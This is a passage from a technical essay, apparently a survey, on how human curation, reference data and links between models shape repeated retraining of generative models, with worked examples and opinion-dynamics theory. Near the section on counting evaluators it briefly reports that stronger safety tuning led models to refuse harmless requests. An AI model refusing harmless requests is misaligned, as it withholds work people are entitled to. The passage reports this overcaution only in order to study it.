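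Some studies of selection don't tell us about human feedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, used a large language model instead of human annotators. Such a study can compare ways of choosing pairs, but its anchor share is zero throughout unless the judge is a frozen grader fitted to human labels.

### Old human data and fresh judgement

Keeping old human data and collecting new human judgements can produce the same human share, but they correct different errors. Only raters can respond to behaviour that emerged after the old data was written, so the old data provides no anchor for new kinds of request.

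Reusing old data also preserves its errors. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data always come from the same biased source, the model converges to that source rather than to the truth. If the bias in new data shrinks over time, the model can recover, but no faster than the bias disappears. Removing the bias therefore requires improving the source, not just adding more data from it. Their "fresh" data were new samples of the same kind of human text, not people's reactions to the model's latest output.

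Old data do have the advantage that people almost certainly wrote them, whereas much recent web text comes at least partly from models. If models wrote a third of the text that a developer counts as fresh and human, a nominal human share of 10% is really below 7%.

### Many shares, but hardly any populations

Most of these experiments train one model, often for six rounds or fewer. They provide some evidence about h but little about N, the number of models. They also cannot test whether human signal given to one model reaches another, or whether models drift in the same direction.

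The multi-model experiments cover small parts of this gap. Wei and colleagues varied the synthetic share and the links, but always used four models. In their work on curation, Zhang and colleagues studied two models and proved that training converges if both have a large enough share of real data. Hodel and West came closest. They varied both the number of language models and the amount of human text, but not the number of people judging the models.

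None of these experiments varies the number of evaluators and the number of models together. One that did could test the linear rule's prediction that, if every evaluator and every peer counts equally, going from 5 models to 17 requires four times as many evaluators to keep the lasting error the same. It would have to run for enough rounds for the error to settle, and the models would have to share a drift.

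## Human curation as selection among model outputs

Curators, who choose which model outputs developers keep for training, are an imperfect example of stubborn agents. Their preferences may never change, but their influence depends on which outputs the model still produces.

Some public training data already comes from curation. The image generator Midjourney produces four images for each prompt, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB contains images that users picked this way.

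### One round of curation

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, used this example to motivate a mathematical model of curation. In each round, the model draws K outputs. A person picks one of them, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward that the person attaches to the output. The next version of the model then trains on many such picks. If it fits them perfectly, the probability of each output x changes as follows:

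p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) H(x)

H(x) = average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)

The average is over rivals drawn from the current model. H(x), the curation operator, is x's frequency among the picks divided by its frequency among the drawn outputs. It cannot exceed K, the value it would have for a rare output that people always picked when it appeared. When K is large, H(x) is e^r(x) divided by the model's average e^r.

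Suppose a model can refuse a borderline request, answer it plainly or answer it with a warning, and these responses have e^r values of 1, 2 and 4. People compare two responses at a time. In the first round, an answer with a warning is paired with a refusal 60% of the time, a plain answer 30% of the time and another answer with a warning 10% of the time. Its chances of winning are 4/5, 2/3 and 1/2 respectively. H for answers with a warning is therefore 2 × (0.6 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 1.46, and their share rises from 10% to 14.6%.

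| Round | Refusal | Plain answer | Answer with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 35.0% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 39.2% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 39.6% | 47.3% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 86.7% |

Plain answers become more common for four rounds before they decline, so a short experiment could give the wrong idea of where people are steering the model. Larger candidate sets speed up these changes. With a very large number of candidates (K), answers with a warning would reach 91% after five rounds.

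Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated curation concentrates the model entirely on its highest-reward outputs. They also linked curation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a very large K, t rounds of curation give the same result as that method with a penalty weight of 1/t, so each further round lets the model move further from its starting point.

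In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a model generated 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. A second reward favoured any image the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classes still became increasingly unequal in size, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

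### What selection cannot restore

In this result, the highest-reward outputs are the best of those the starting model could already produce. If the starting model in the example had given answers with a warning zero probability, it would have converged to plain answers, however much people preferred the warning. Under the linear rule, by contrast, training eventually erases the effect of the starting positions.

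Outputs with equal reward also keep their starting proportions. If two outputs share the highest reward and one starts out nine times as common as the other, it stays nine times as common.

With a very large K, each round raises the mean of e^r by the variance of e^r divided by that mean. In the example, the first round would raise the mean from 1.6 to 2.125. A curator's influence therefore depends on how much the outputs differ in reward, and disappears when they do not differ. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* that if tastes are fixed, purely curated training stops changing a model exactly when all its remaining outputs have the same reward, even if that reward is low.

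Real language models rarely give an output a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect. If an output appears once in a million draws and people compare 10,000 pairs per round, there is only a 2% chance that anyone sees it in a given round.

Reference data can restore kinds of output that curators cannot. Suppose the model in the example now only refuses, and the original mix of 60% refusals, 30% plain answers and 10% answers with a warning is available as reference data. The table shows the share of answers with a warning after ten rounds.

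| Training data | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|
| Curated pairs only | 0% |
| 10% reference data, 90% uncurated output | 6.5% |
| 10% reference data, 90% curated pairs | 41% |

The reference data reintroduce the lost output, and the curators then make it more common by selecting it. The curators have no effect alone because they can't select an output that the models no longer produce, but adding them to the reference data has a far larger effect than using the reference data alone.

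### How much reference data guarantees stability

In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended this model to raters who differ. They added a random adjustment to each candidate's reward to represent both differences between raters and a single rater's inconsistency. They then studied finite and infinite K, each with and without reference data.

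| | No reference data | Some reference data in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Finite K | Converges to the highest-reward outputs, but unstable | Converges and is stable if the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K; smaller shares unresolved |
| Infinite K | Converges to the highest-reward outputs, but unstable | Converges at any positive reference share if the reference data include some of the highest-reward outputs; stable under a similar condition |

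When raters differ, the "highest-reward" output is the one with the highest average e^r across raters, a measure that gives extra weight to high rewards. Suppose one output gets a reward of 3 from a tenth of raters and 0 from the rest, while another gets 1 from everyone. With a very large K, the first output wins because its average e^r is 2.9 and the other's is 2.7.

Unstable means that a tiny change in rewards can completely change the eventual outcome. If two outputs have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the model ends up producing only the first. Raising the second reward by 0.02 makes it produce only the second. But reaching that outcome may take many rounds. With a gap of 0.01, the odds in favor of the higher-reward output take about 69 rounds to double, even with a very large K. The instability therefore matters less over a few model versions than one might expect from the theorem.

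When people pick from K candidates, mixing in reference data is guaranteed to shrink the difference between models if the reference share exceeds one half for K = 2, three quarters for K = 4 and nine tenths for K = 10. The threshold comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose two models produce different outputs with probability d. Two sets of K candidates then differ with probability at most Kd, and people can make different picks only if the sets differ. Curation therefore magnifies the difference at most K times. Mixing in a reference share α multiplies the difference by 1 − α, so the difference must shrink if K(1 − α) is below one.

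The same quantity limits the effect of errors in the rewards. With K = 4 and a reference share of 0.8, changing every reward by up to 0.1 cannot shift the probability of any set of outputs by more than 10 percentage points, no matter how long training continues.

These shares are far larger than the averaging rule requires. Under that rule, any positive share that reaches every model ensures convergence, and a share of about 9% limits the error to ten points when the drift is one point per round. But Zhao and colleagues prove only that a share above 1 − 1/K is sufficient, and leave open what happens below it.

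There are good reasons to doubt that so much reference data is necessary. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as K grows, yet with infinite K any positive share can be enough. For a model with two possible outputs and raters who share one reward, any positive reference share is enough at every K, provided that the reference data contain both outputs. The preferred output's next share, plotted against its current share, is a curve that rises ever more slowly. With reference data, the curve starts above zero and ends below one, so it crosses the line where the next share equals the current share exactly once, and the model moves towards that crossing from any starting point.

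The magnification in the worst-case argument does occur, but it is temporary. When people strongly prefer a rare output, its share can grow almost K-fold in a round, and this growth slows as the output becomes common.

Experiments by Wei, Xie and colleagues also suggest that guarantees of this kind are very loose. They proved convergence when users' tastes slowly follow the model's output, provided the curated share of the training data is small enough. At the settings of their main image experiments, that share would have to be less than about one ten-billionth. In one run it was 67%, and after 20 rounds each of the four classes they wanted to protect still made up between 8% and 11% of the images. They had chosen the reference data to favour those classes, and 20 rounds cannot establish long-run convergence, but the model did not collapse, whereas it did without reference data.

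But a larger reference share also weakens the curators' influence. In the example with three responses and K = 2, the model settles as follows.

| Reference share | Refusal | Plain answer | Answer with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 9.8% | 79.5% |
| 0.5 | 49.4% | 33.7% | 16.9% |

With a 0.5 share of reference data, at the edge of the guarantee, the model stays close to those data and gives people's preferred response only 17% of the time. This is useful if the reference data reflect what people want now, but harmful if they preserve old habits. A large share makes more sense when the curators are untrustworthy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against malicious curation.

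These results concern a single model. Curating one of several connected models can backfire, as Zhang and colleagues found.

### Two curators in sequence

Developers and users often both select what a model learns from. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as an Owner and users as a Public. In each round, the Owner picks outputs for training, the model trains on them, and the Public picks from the new model's outputs. The Public's picks join the data pool for later rounds.

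The paper identifies three long-run regimes. If the Owner and the Public have the same favourite outputs, the model collapses onto them. If their favourites overlap, only the overlap survives. If they have no favourites in common, the Public determines only which of the Owner's favourites survive. The paper attributes this last result to the Owner moving first.

Moving first does not by itself give the Owner that advantage. With large pools, if both selections take full effect in every round, the Owner multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to e^r_O and the Public by one proportional to e^r_P. The combined factor is proportional to e^(r_O + r_P) regardless of who selects first, so the output with the highest r_O + r_P comes to dominate. If the Public's preferences are stronger than the Owner's, that may be the Public's favourite.

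The Owner dominates the Public because of an assumption about the data. The paper sets the next model equal to the distribution that the Owner selected, and treats the pool the Owner selects from next as a sample of the current model's output. The Public's picks enter the dataset but have no effect on the next model in these equations.

Taken literally, the equations imply that the Owner's favourites keep their starting proportions forever, so the Public cannot even choose among them. The Public could do so only if its cumulative influence kept growing, but ever more slowly relative to the Owner's. This could happen if the Public's picks made up a shrinking share of the training data.

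The experiments do not settle whether the Owner's place in the sequence matters, because the two selections were unequal. In a simulation with points on a plane, the Owner kept 100 points from a pool of at least 1,000, while the Public kept 50 out of 200. Each preferred a circle, and in the full-conflict case the circles did not overlap. The points ended up on the side of the Owner's circle nearest the Public's. Under the paper's reward formula, the nearest point of the Public's circle has the same joint score. Two equally strong selections should have left points in both places, so the result probably reflects the Owner's stricter selection rather than its place in the sequence.

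A test with GPT-2 is harder to interpret because the paper gives two different ranges for the Owner's preferred sentence length. The Owner kept 1,000 of 10,000 sentences and the Public kept 1,000 of 2,000, each selecting for a different length. When their preferences fully conflicted, the model settled at around four words per sentence. The main text says the Owner preferred one to three words and the Public five or six, so four would be a compromise. However, a figure caption gives the Owner's range as three to four words, in which case the result would match the Owner's preference.

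### Curators who take turns

Two groups can also share control by taking turns, so that each pick reflects the preferences of only one of them. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied this arrangement. One reward governs a pick with probability q, and the other with probability 1 − q. With a large K, the update is

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) × (q e^r_1(x) / Z_1 + (1 − q) e^r_2(x) / Z_2)

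where Z_1 and Z_2 are the model's current averages of e^r_1 and e^r_2. The two weights now add instead of multiplying, so an output that one group loves can survive even if the other group dislikes it. If the groups' favourites are far enough apart and no compromise is attractive enough to both, the model approaches a mix in which the first group's favourites have a share of q.

The difference can be large. Suppose the Owner gives three outputs rewards of 2, 0 and 1.2, while the Public gives them 0, 2 and 1.2. The outputs start equally common, and K is very large. After ten rounds, their shares are as follows.

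| Who selects | Owner's favourite | Public's favourite | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Owner, as in the equations of *The Alignment Game* | 99.97% | almost 0% | 0.03% |
| Both in every round | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Each for half of the picks | 47.7% | 47.7% | 4.6% |

The same preferences can therefore lead to domination, compromise or two separate camps, depending on how the pipeline combines them. Even when the groups take turns, a better compromise, with a reward of 1.5 from each group, would eventually displace both favourites.

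Taking turns is also a counterexample to the main theorem of *The Alignment Game*. According to the theorem, when curators disagree, no repeated curation of this kind can preserve the favourites of both, give both equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting mix. Suppose there are only two outputs, each the favourite of one group, and the groups have equally strong preferences and each control half of the picks. With large pools, the model converges to half of each output from any starting mix that includes both, so all three conditions hold. The theorem may apply to two curators who act in sequence, but it does not cover every way of combining their choices.

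Small sets of candidates make it harder for a minority's preferences to survive. Suppose the groups strongly dislike each other's favourites, and the minority's favourite has become rare. When the minority picks from K candidates, the share of that output grows at most K-fold. When the majority picks, it almost never chooses that output. The share therefore grows overall only if qK exceeds one, where q is the minority's share of the picks. With K = 3, the favourite of a minority that makes 40% of the picks ends up as only 20% of the output, and the favourite of one that makes 30% disappears.

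Falahati and colleagues found a similar break in their image experiments, although small sets may not be the cause. They measured the diversity of CIFAR-10 classes by entropy, which is zero when every image belongs to one class. With two groups, entropy was 1.098 when each controlled half of the picks, 0.791 at a 40–60 split, and only 0.036 at a 30–70 split. If the images at the 30–70 split had been mixed in proportion to the picks, their entropy would have been at least 0.61. The measured 0.036 means that more than 99% of them belonged to a single class. If people choose from four images per prompt, as on Midjourney, the calculation for small sets predicts that a sharply opposed taste held by less than a quarter of users would disappear.

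## How curating one model can misalign another

Ferbach and colleagues proved that curation moves a model towards what people prefer when a single model trains on its own output. Zhang and colleagues added a second model and found that giving one model more curated data can lower the alignment of the other, and sometimes of the curated model itself. They define alignment as the average reward that a model's outputs earn on a fixed set of test inputs.

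### When two models settle

In every round, both models retrain on a mix of reference data, model outputs and curated outputs. Some of the generated data, curated or not, comes from the other model. The pair converges to a single stable point if reference data makes up a large enough share of each model's mix.

The proof gives a formula for the minimum reference share, which is always above 75%, leaving less than 25% for synthetic data. This minimum rises with the number of candidates people choose from. With four candidates, and with outputs and rewards that can change as fast as their inputs but no faster, it exceeds 95%. This is a cautious guarantee, since the image models in the same paper settled with reference shares of 40% to 50%.

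A second theorem uses a measure of how strongly retraining responds to the models' current state instead of the reference share. It guarantees that two identical models converge if a change in the pair moves each model's next version by less than a quarter as much, whether the models update together or in turn.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that when the reference share is above the required level, each model's final alignment differs from what it would be with reference data alone by at most a constant times the synthetic share.

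### Self-influence and cross-influence

Suppose a developer adds curated examples to model A's training data and leaves model B's pipeline alone. Self-influence is the long-run effect on A's alignment, per unit of curated share, and cross-influence is the effect on B's. In simplified notation,

self-influence = g_A · (S_A v) / (1 − c)

cross-influence = g_B · (S_B T v) / (1 − c)

c is A's curated share, and v is the direction in which curated data alone would move A. The vectors g_A and g_B are the directions that would most improve each model's alignment. T maps a change in A to a change in B, and S_A and S_B sum the effects of changes passing back and forth between the models. The dot product multiplies matching entries and sums them, so it is positive when two directions point broadly the same way. The factor 1/(1 − c) appears because extra curated data dilute the rest of the mix.

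If the models respond linearly, S_A is the kind of series that gave the convergence point of the averaging rule:

S_A = I + G + G² + … = (I − G)^(−1)

where G is the part of a change in A that returns to A after passing through B.

With a single value dimension, G is a number g. The pair is stable only if g lies between −1 and 1, which makes 1/(1 − g) positive, so a push that helps A in the first round also helps it in the long run. With two or more dimensions, a push that helps A in the first round may not help it in the long run.

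### How a gain becomes a loss

Suppose people value complete answers and good warnings equally. The answers they pick from model A are one point better than average on warnings but 0.2 points worse on completeness. Model B trains on A's answers, and A trains on B's. Ninety percent of any change in completeness comes back to A this way, but none of the change in warnings does, because B's developer strips warnings out of the training text.

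In the notation above, G is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0, the push is (−0.2, 1), and alignment is measured along (1, 1). The table shows how far A has moved from where it would have been without the extra curation.

| Rounds | Completeness | Warnings | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 1 | +0.80 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 1 | +0.46 |
| 6 | −0.94 | 1 | +0.06 |
| 7 | −1.04 | 1 | −0.04 |
| 20 | −1.76 | 1 | −0.76 |
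| Long run | −2.00 | 1 | −1.00 |

The gain in warnings has to be made again each round, while the small loss in completeness accumulates to ten times its original size, as drift does on a dimension with an anchor share of 0.1. Model B does even worse, ending 1.8 points less complete with no better warnings, so its alignment falls from the first round in which it trains on A's new answers.

A developer who tested the extra curation for six rounds would conclude that it helped A. The long-run effect would be positive only if less than 80% of a change in completeness returned, that is, if the anchor share on completeness were raised above 0.2.

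The curators in this example need not have the wrong preferences. When people choose from many candidates, the shift in the average answer depends on both what people like and how the candidates vary. Suppose completeness and warnings follow a joint bell curve with variances of 0.3 and 1.5 and a covariance of −0.5, so that answers with better warnings tend to be less complete. Curators whose reward is the sum of the two qualities will produce exactly the push (−0.2, 1).

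The example assumes that the push stays the same as answers become less complete. Real curators might care more about completeness as it becomes scarce, and the loss would stop earlier.

Nor is a second model strictly necessary. In the linear calculation, a single model with the same G, produced by training on its own output, would show the same reversal. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with the isolated case, in which curation always helps, but their proof for that case assumes that curation pushes almost exactly in the direction of better alignment. In the example, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is only 0.55. (A cosine of one means that they coincide.)

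They also give a condition that guarantees more curation helps in a pair of models. Even its tightest form would require a cosine above 0.995 here. A direct calculation with this G shows that any cosine above 0.82 is safe, so failing their condition is weak evidence of danger.

### Opinions on linked topics

In the example, the two dimensions differ in how strongly they feed back, but neither affects the other. The extension of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to several topics covers the case in which they do. In *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Parsegov and colleagues write the links between topics as a table C, and x_i becomes a list of opinions. With anchor shares in place of their susceptibilities, the update is

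x_i(t+1) = (1 − h_i) C × sum_j w_ij x_j(t) + h_i a_i

Each entry of C is the weight of one topic in forming the next opinion on another. The group is stable if the product of the spectral radii of (I − H)W and C is below one. If all anchor shares equal h and C has a spectral radius of 1.2, h must exceed one sixth, so a positive share is no longer always enough.

The paper's main example has four people discussing fish in general and salmon in particular. The influence weights come from an earlier experiment with a small group, but the opinions are invented. One person is fully stubborn and rates fish at 75 and salmon at −50. Another starts at 25 on both. If the topics are independent, this second person ends at 60 on fish and −19.3 on salmon. Suppose instead that the next opinion on salmon gives 70% weight to salmon and 30% to fish, and the next opinion on fish gives 80% weight to fish and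 20% to salmon. The same person then ends at 39.2 on fish and 12.0 on salmon.

The stubborn person's opinions and place in the network are the same in both cases, yet the final opinion on salmon has the opposite sign. Evaluators who rate only one quality of an answer could likewise move another quality in a direction that nobody chose. Predicting that direction requires knowing the links, which researchers often leave out. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), for example, restates the linked model and then assumes that the topics are uncorrelated. *Continuous-time Opinion Dynamics on Multiple Interdependent Topics* (2018) argues that a person's opinions on different topics probably do influence each other.

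### An example that never reaches its fixed point

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a text model that writes captions for images and an image model that draws from captions. Each model's state is a pair of numbers. The text model copies the image model's state and adds the push from curation, which is (1, −1) per unit of curated share. The image model multiplies the text model's state by

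W_2 = (1/7) × [−9, 6; 6, 3]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Alignment is the first number in the text model's state, so curation improves it by one at first. The formula for self-influence gives −1/2 in the long run.

The arithmetic is correct, but repeated retraining would not converge to this result. W_2 has eigenvalues of about 0.78 and −1.64. Because of the second, part of any disturbance changes sign and grows by 64% on each pass through both models. If the text model updates first and the image model follows, the effect on alignment over the first five rounds is 1, −1.1, 2.0, −3.5 and 5.2, and it keeps growing in size. The example also violates the convergence condition of the theorem behind the formula.

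If the text model moved only halfway towards its new best fit in each round, the swings would die out and alignment would settle at −1/2. Fine-tuning often stops short of the best fit, so this outcome is possible, though not under the full retraining that the paper assumes.

The stable example with completeness and warnings avoids this problem, but it too fails the theorem's convergence condition. For linear pairs like the caption example, that condition keeps the round-trip effect G below one sixteenth. A reversal would then require the curation and alignment directions to be nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below about 0.06. Reversal is therefore mainly a risk for pairs that are stable but too tightly coupled for the guarantee to apply.

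In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence from a 100-round simulation of two models. Each model has 24 numbers, grouped into 12 pairs. The link from the curated model to the other one rotates each pair by an angle between −80° and 85° and shrinks it to at most 95% of its size, so the system is stable. Under weak coupling, a little more curation improved both models. Under strong coupling, it still improved the curated model but lowered the other model's alignment, even though the change passed on to it initially pointed in a helpful direction. The simulation therefore confirms a reversal in cross-influence, not self-influence. Across the pairs, some effects were amplified, some weakened and some reversed.

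### Warm and cool images

The image experiment used two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. One model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. A formula represented these preferences by scoring images on how much strongly coloured area fell in the red-to-yellow or cyan-to-blue range, with a small penalty for straying from the dataset's usual colour statistics.

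At first, each model's training data was half real images and half curated output. The researchers then added 2,000 curated images to the warm model's 8,000 training images per round, which raised its curated share from 50% to 60% and lowered its real share to 40%. They compared the models after 54 rounds in each of six settings, which differed in how much generated data the models took from each other.

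| Setting | Warm model's generated data from the cool model | Cool model's generated data from the warm model | Result for the warm model | Result for the cool model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0% | 100% | Gained | Lost |
| A2 | 20% | At least 40% | Gained | Reward near or below zero |
| A3 | Up to 30% | At least 40% | Gained | Reward near or below zero |
| A4 | Over 30% | Less than in A3 | Lost | Gained |
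| A5 | 20% | 30% | Gained | Cool tones faded |
| A6 | 70% | 80% | Little change | Little change |

In A4, extra curation for the warm model made it less satisfying to its own users and helped the cool model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to conflicting preferences. So much of the curated data came from the cool model that the data no longer moved the warm model towards warm colours.

That explanation works with colour on a single axis, where real images are at 0 and warmer images are above it. The example assumes that each model's own users pick from its output before the other model trains on the picks, and that picking shifts the average by one point towards their taste. The averaging rule then gives the following positions before and after the warm model's curated share rises to 0.6. For A4, the example also assumes that the warm model takes 40% of its generated data from the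 cool model and the cool model takes 10% from the warm one.

| Setting | Warm model | Cool model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.25 |
| A4 | −0.07 → −0.09 | −0.733 → −0.735 |
| A5 | 0.47 → 0.66 | −0.20 → −0.16 |
| A6 | −0.12 → −0.16 | 0.28 → 0.26 |

The calculation matches the reported pattern in all four settings. In A4, the warm model's curated data are on average cooler than real images, so adding more of them makes the model cooler. If the warm model's users instead chose all the curated images it trained on, including those from the cool model, it would move from 0.52 to 0.69 in the same calculation. The effect of curated data therefore depends on who chose the images as well as how many there are, and the label "human-curated" doesn't identify who chose them.

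The images also limit what the experiment can show about ordinary training. In A1 and A5, many became blurry fields of almost uniform colour with no recognisable object, because such images score best under the colour formula. In A6, the models' colours swung back and forth before settling near those of real images, which left both groups of users with low rewards. Zhang and colleagues describe these set-ups as stress tests and existence proofs.

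### When the test inputs miss the change

The language experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters. One copy summarised long news articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other's side, with no reference data, so the summariser learned from short texts and the paraphraser from long articles. The rewards were again formulas. For example, the summariser received a higher reward for summaries of about 12 tokens that used the article's most frequent words without copying long phrases.

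Each model's reward hardly changed on its own task. The rewards rose when the researchers gave each model the other task's inputs but still scored it with its own reward formula. Training had changed both models, but mostly on inputs their usual tests did not include.

Zhang and colleagues call this preference domain mismatch. They show that a change in a model can affect its measured alignment only by changing its output probabilities on the test inputs. A developer monitoring refusal rates on medical questions could therefore see no change while a peer's output was shifting the model's refusals on legal questions. The experiment did not vary the curated share, so it does not test for a sign reversal in language models.

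### When a count of evaluators misleads

An anchor share on one dimension remains a good guide if all the dimensions people care about feed back equally strongly and do not affect one another. The long-run effect of curation is then its first-round effect multiplied by 1/(1 − g), so its sign cannot change.

The number of evaluators is a misleading measure when human feedback has a side effect on a poorly anchored dimension. In the example with completeness and warnings, the two dimensions behave as if they had anchor shares of 0.1 and 1, an average of 0.55, yet more curation still made the model worse. Hiring more people to judge warnings would increase the loss. The same people would do more good by writing or rating complete answers, though the number of evaluators would not change. Safety training is a plausible real case, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which stronger safety tuning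 led models to refuse harmless requests.

They suggest estimating the matrices in their formulas through small experiments, so that a developer can predict the direction of the effect without a long run, but they acknowledge that the estimates are noisy and hard to obtain for large models. Comparing alignment only before and after a round or two would be unreliable, because it measures the immediate effect and misses how it accumulates over later rounds. Recording each value separately would help. In the example, the completeness score falls from the first round, while the combined score stays positive until the seventh.

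One counterexample from two small models is enough to refute the claim that more curation always improves alignment, but it is little evidence of how often more curation makes alignment worse. The curated model did worse in only one of six image settings. In that setting, the preferences were directly opposed and the reward favoured degenerate images. Zhang and colleagues expect the effects to be at least as strong among more than two models, where changes can spread more indirectly, but they did not test this. In a more informative experiment, people would curate one language model in steps, keep reference data at a fixed share of its training data rather than a fixed number of examples, and track several values in both models over dozens of rounds.

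## How polarization arises

Averaging draws models together, so a population of averaging models needs some further ingredient before it can divide into lasting camps. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, proved a version of this for networks in which influence runs equally in both directions. They took each linked pair, squared the distance between the two opinions, multiplied it by the weight of the link, and added up the results:

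disagreement = sum of w_ij (x_i − x_j)² over all linked pairs

A round of DeGroot averaging never raises this total, however strongly people prefer to listen to others like themselves. This is also true if some people never change their opinions.

The theorem doesn't rule out models moving apart. The total leaves out pairs with no link between them, so the distance between those can grow. It also includes links to stubborn agents, so even linked models can move apart while the total falls. For example, two models both start at 0.5, one with evaluators at 0 and the other with evaluators at 1. Each has an anchor share of 0.1 and takes 5% of its peer signal from the other model and the rest from its own previous version. The models end 0.53 apart, yet the total falls from 0.05 to 0.024 because each has moved much closer to its own evaluators.

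Dandekar and colleagues call a process polarizing only if it increases disagreement, but a population can remain split even if disagreement does not increase. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, repeat an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four people's opinions start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The range shrinks from 60 points to 15, but two camps remain.

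### Evaluators who disagree

Two sets of evaluators with different targets are enough to keep models apart, since stubborn agents who disagree rule out full agreement. The size of the gap follows from the update rule. Let one group of models have evaluators at 0 and an equally large group have evaluators at 1. Every model has an anchor share of h and takes a share c of its peer signal from the other group. If x_0 and x_1 are the groups' average positions, then

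x_0(t+1) = (1 − h)((1 − c) x_0(t) + c x_1(t))

x_1(t+1) = (1 − h)((1 − c) x_1(t) + c x_0(t)) + h

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap d between the groups:

d(t+1) = (1 − h)(1 − 2c) d(t) + h

At the convergence point the gap no longer changes, so

d = h / (h + 2c(1 − h))

| Anchor share h | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
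| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

More anchored feedback splits the population further. At c = 0.05, raising the anchor share from 0.1 to 0.5 widens the gap between the groups from 0.53 to 0.91 and reduces each group's distance from its own evaluators from 0.24 to 0.05. Even when the groups mix completely (c = 0.5), a gap equal to the anchor share, h, remains.

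Drift that affects both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction, so the distance between the groups can exactly match the formula's prediction even when both are far from what their users want.

Collecting feedback from separate user groups is the training practice most likely to produce this. If people choose the model they find more agreeable, each model's evaluators become less representative even though nobody has changed their mind. If users are at 0 or 1 and each model draws 60% of its audience from a different side, the two audiences average 0.4 and 0.6, so the models' targets are 0.2 apart. If sorting raises each majority to 90%, the targets are 0.8 apart. At h = 0.1 and c = 0.05, this increases the lasting gap between the models from 0.11 to 0.42.

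*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) tested whether feedback from such audiences changes models. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback, one from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans and the other from the reverse. Both copies had the same training questions and candidate answers. After relatively light training, the copies chose different answers on unseen questions that divide the parties 3.1% of the time for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, and stronger training produced more separation.

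Those percentages amount to five or six questions in a test set of 160. The researchers also did not train two copies separately on the same audience's feedback, so some of the difference may be random variation between training runs. The increase under stronger training doesn't rule this out, because stronger training could increase random variation too. The two copies did not learn from each other, so the experiment doesn't test how c affects the gap.

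Training a model on a group's feedback about one subject does not necessarily give it the group's other opinions. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tuned one model on the preferences of fans of coastal teams and another on those of fans of southern teams. Both models gave more varied political answers than the original model, but their answers were similar to each other's. The southern model sometimes gave gay marriage a score of 1 out of 9, followed by the explanation that "Marriage equality is a basic human right". Feedback from separate audiences may therefore make models disagree on the questions those audiences judge, while only making their other positions less coherent.

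### When opposed evaluators keep a model moving

The gap formula assumes that each model receives a steady mix of signals. In the random pairwise meetings that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, a model receives a signal from only one source at a time, so stubborn agents with opposing positions keep its position fluctuating forever, although the probability of finding it in any given range settles in the long run. At each meeting, an agent moves a fraction θ of the way towards the other agent.

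For a model that meets evaluators at 0 and 1 equally often, and no one else, the long-run variance is

θ / (4(2 − θ))

With θ = 0.1, the model's typical distance from its average of 0.5 is 0.11. With θ = 0.5, it is 0.29, and the model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who fine-tuned one model on alternating batches from two opposed user groups could see similar swings, which smaller updates would reduce.

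Fluctuation can look like polarization when each model is measured only once. Two models that independently follow this process with θ = 0.5 will be a third of the scale apart on average, even though they have the same long-run average. Repeated measurements would show that they often switch which one is higher.

### Learning only from similar peers

Models can also remain apart when their evaluators agree, if each one ignores positions too far from its own. Krause proposed such a rule in 1997, and he and Hegselmann studied it with computer simulations. In the Hegselmann-Krause rule, an agent gives equal weight to everyone within its confidence range ε, including itself, and no weight to anyone else:

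x_i(t+1) = average of x_j(t) over all j with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε

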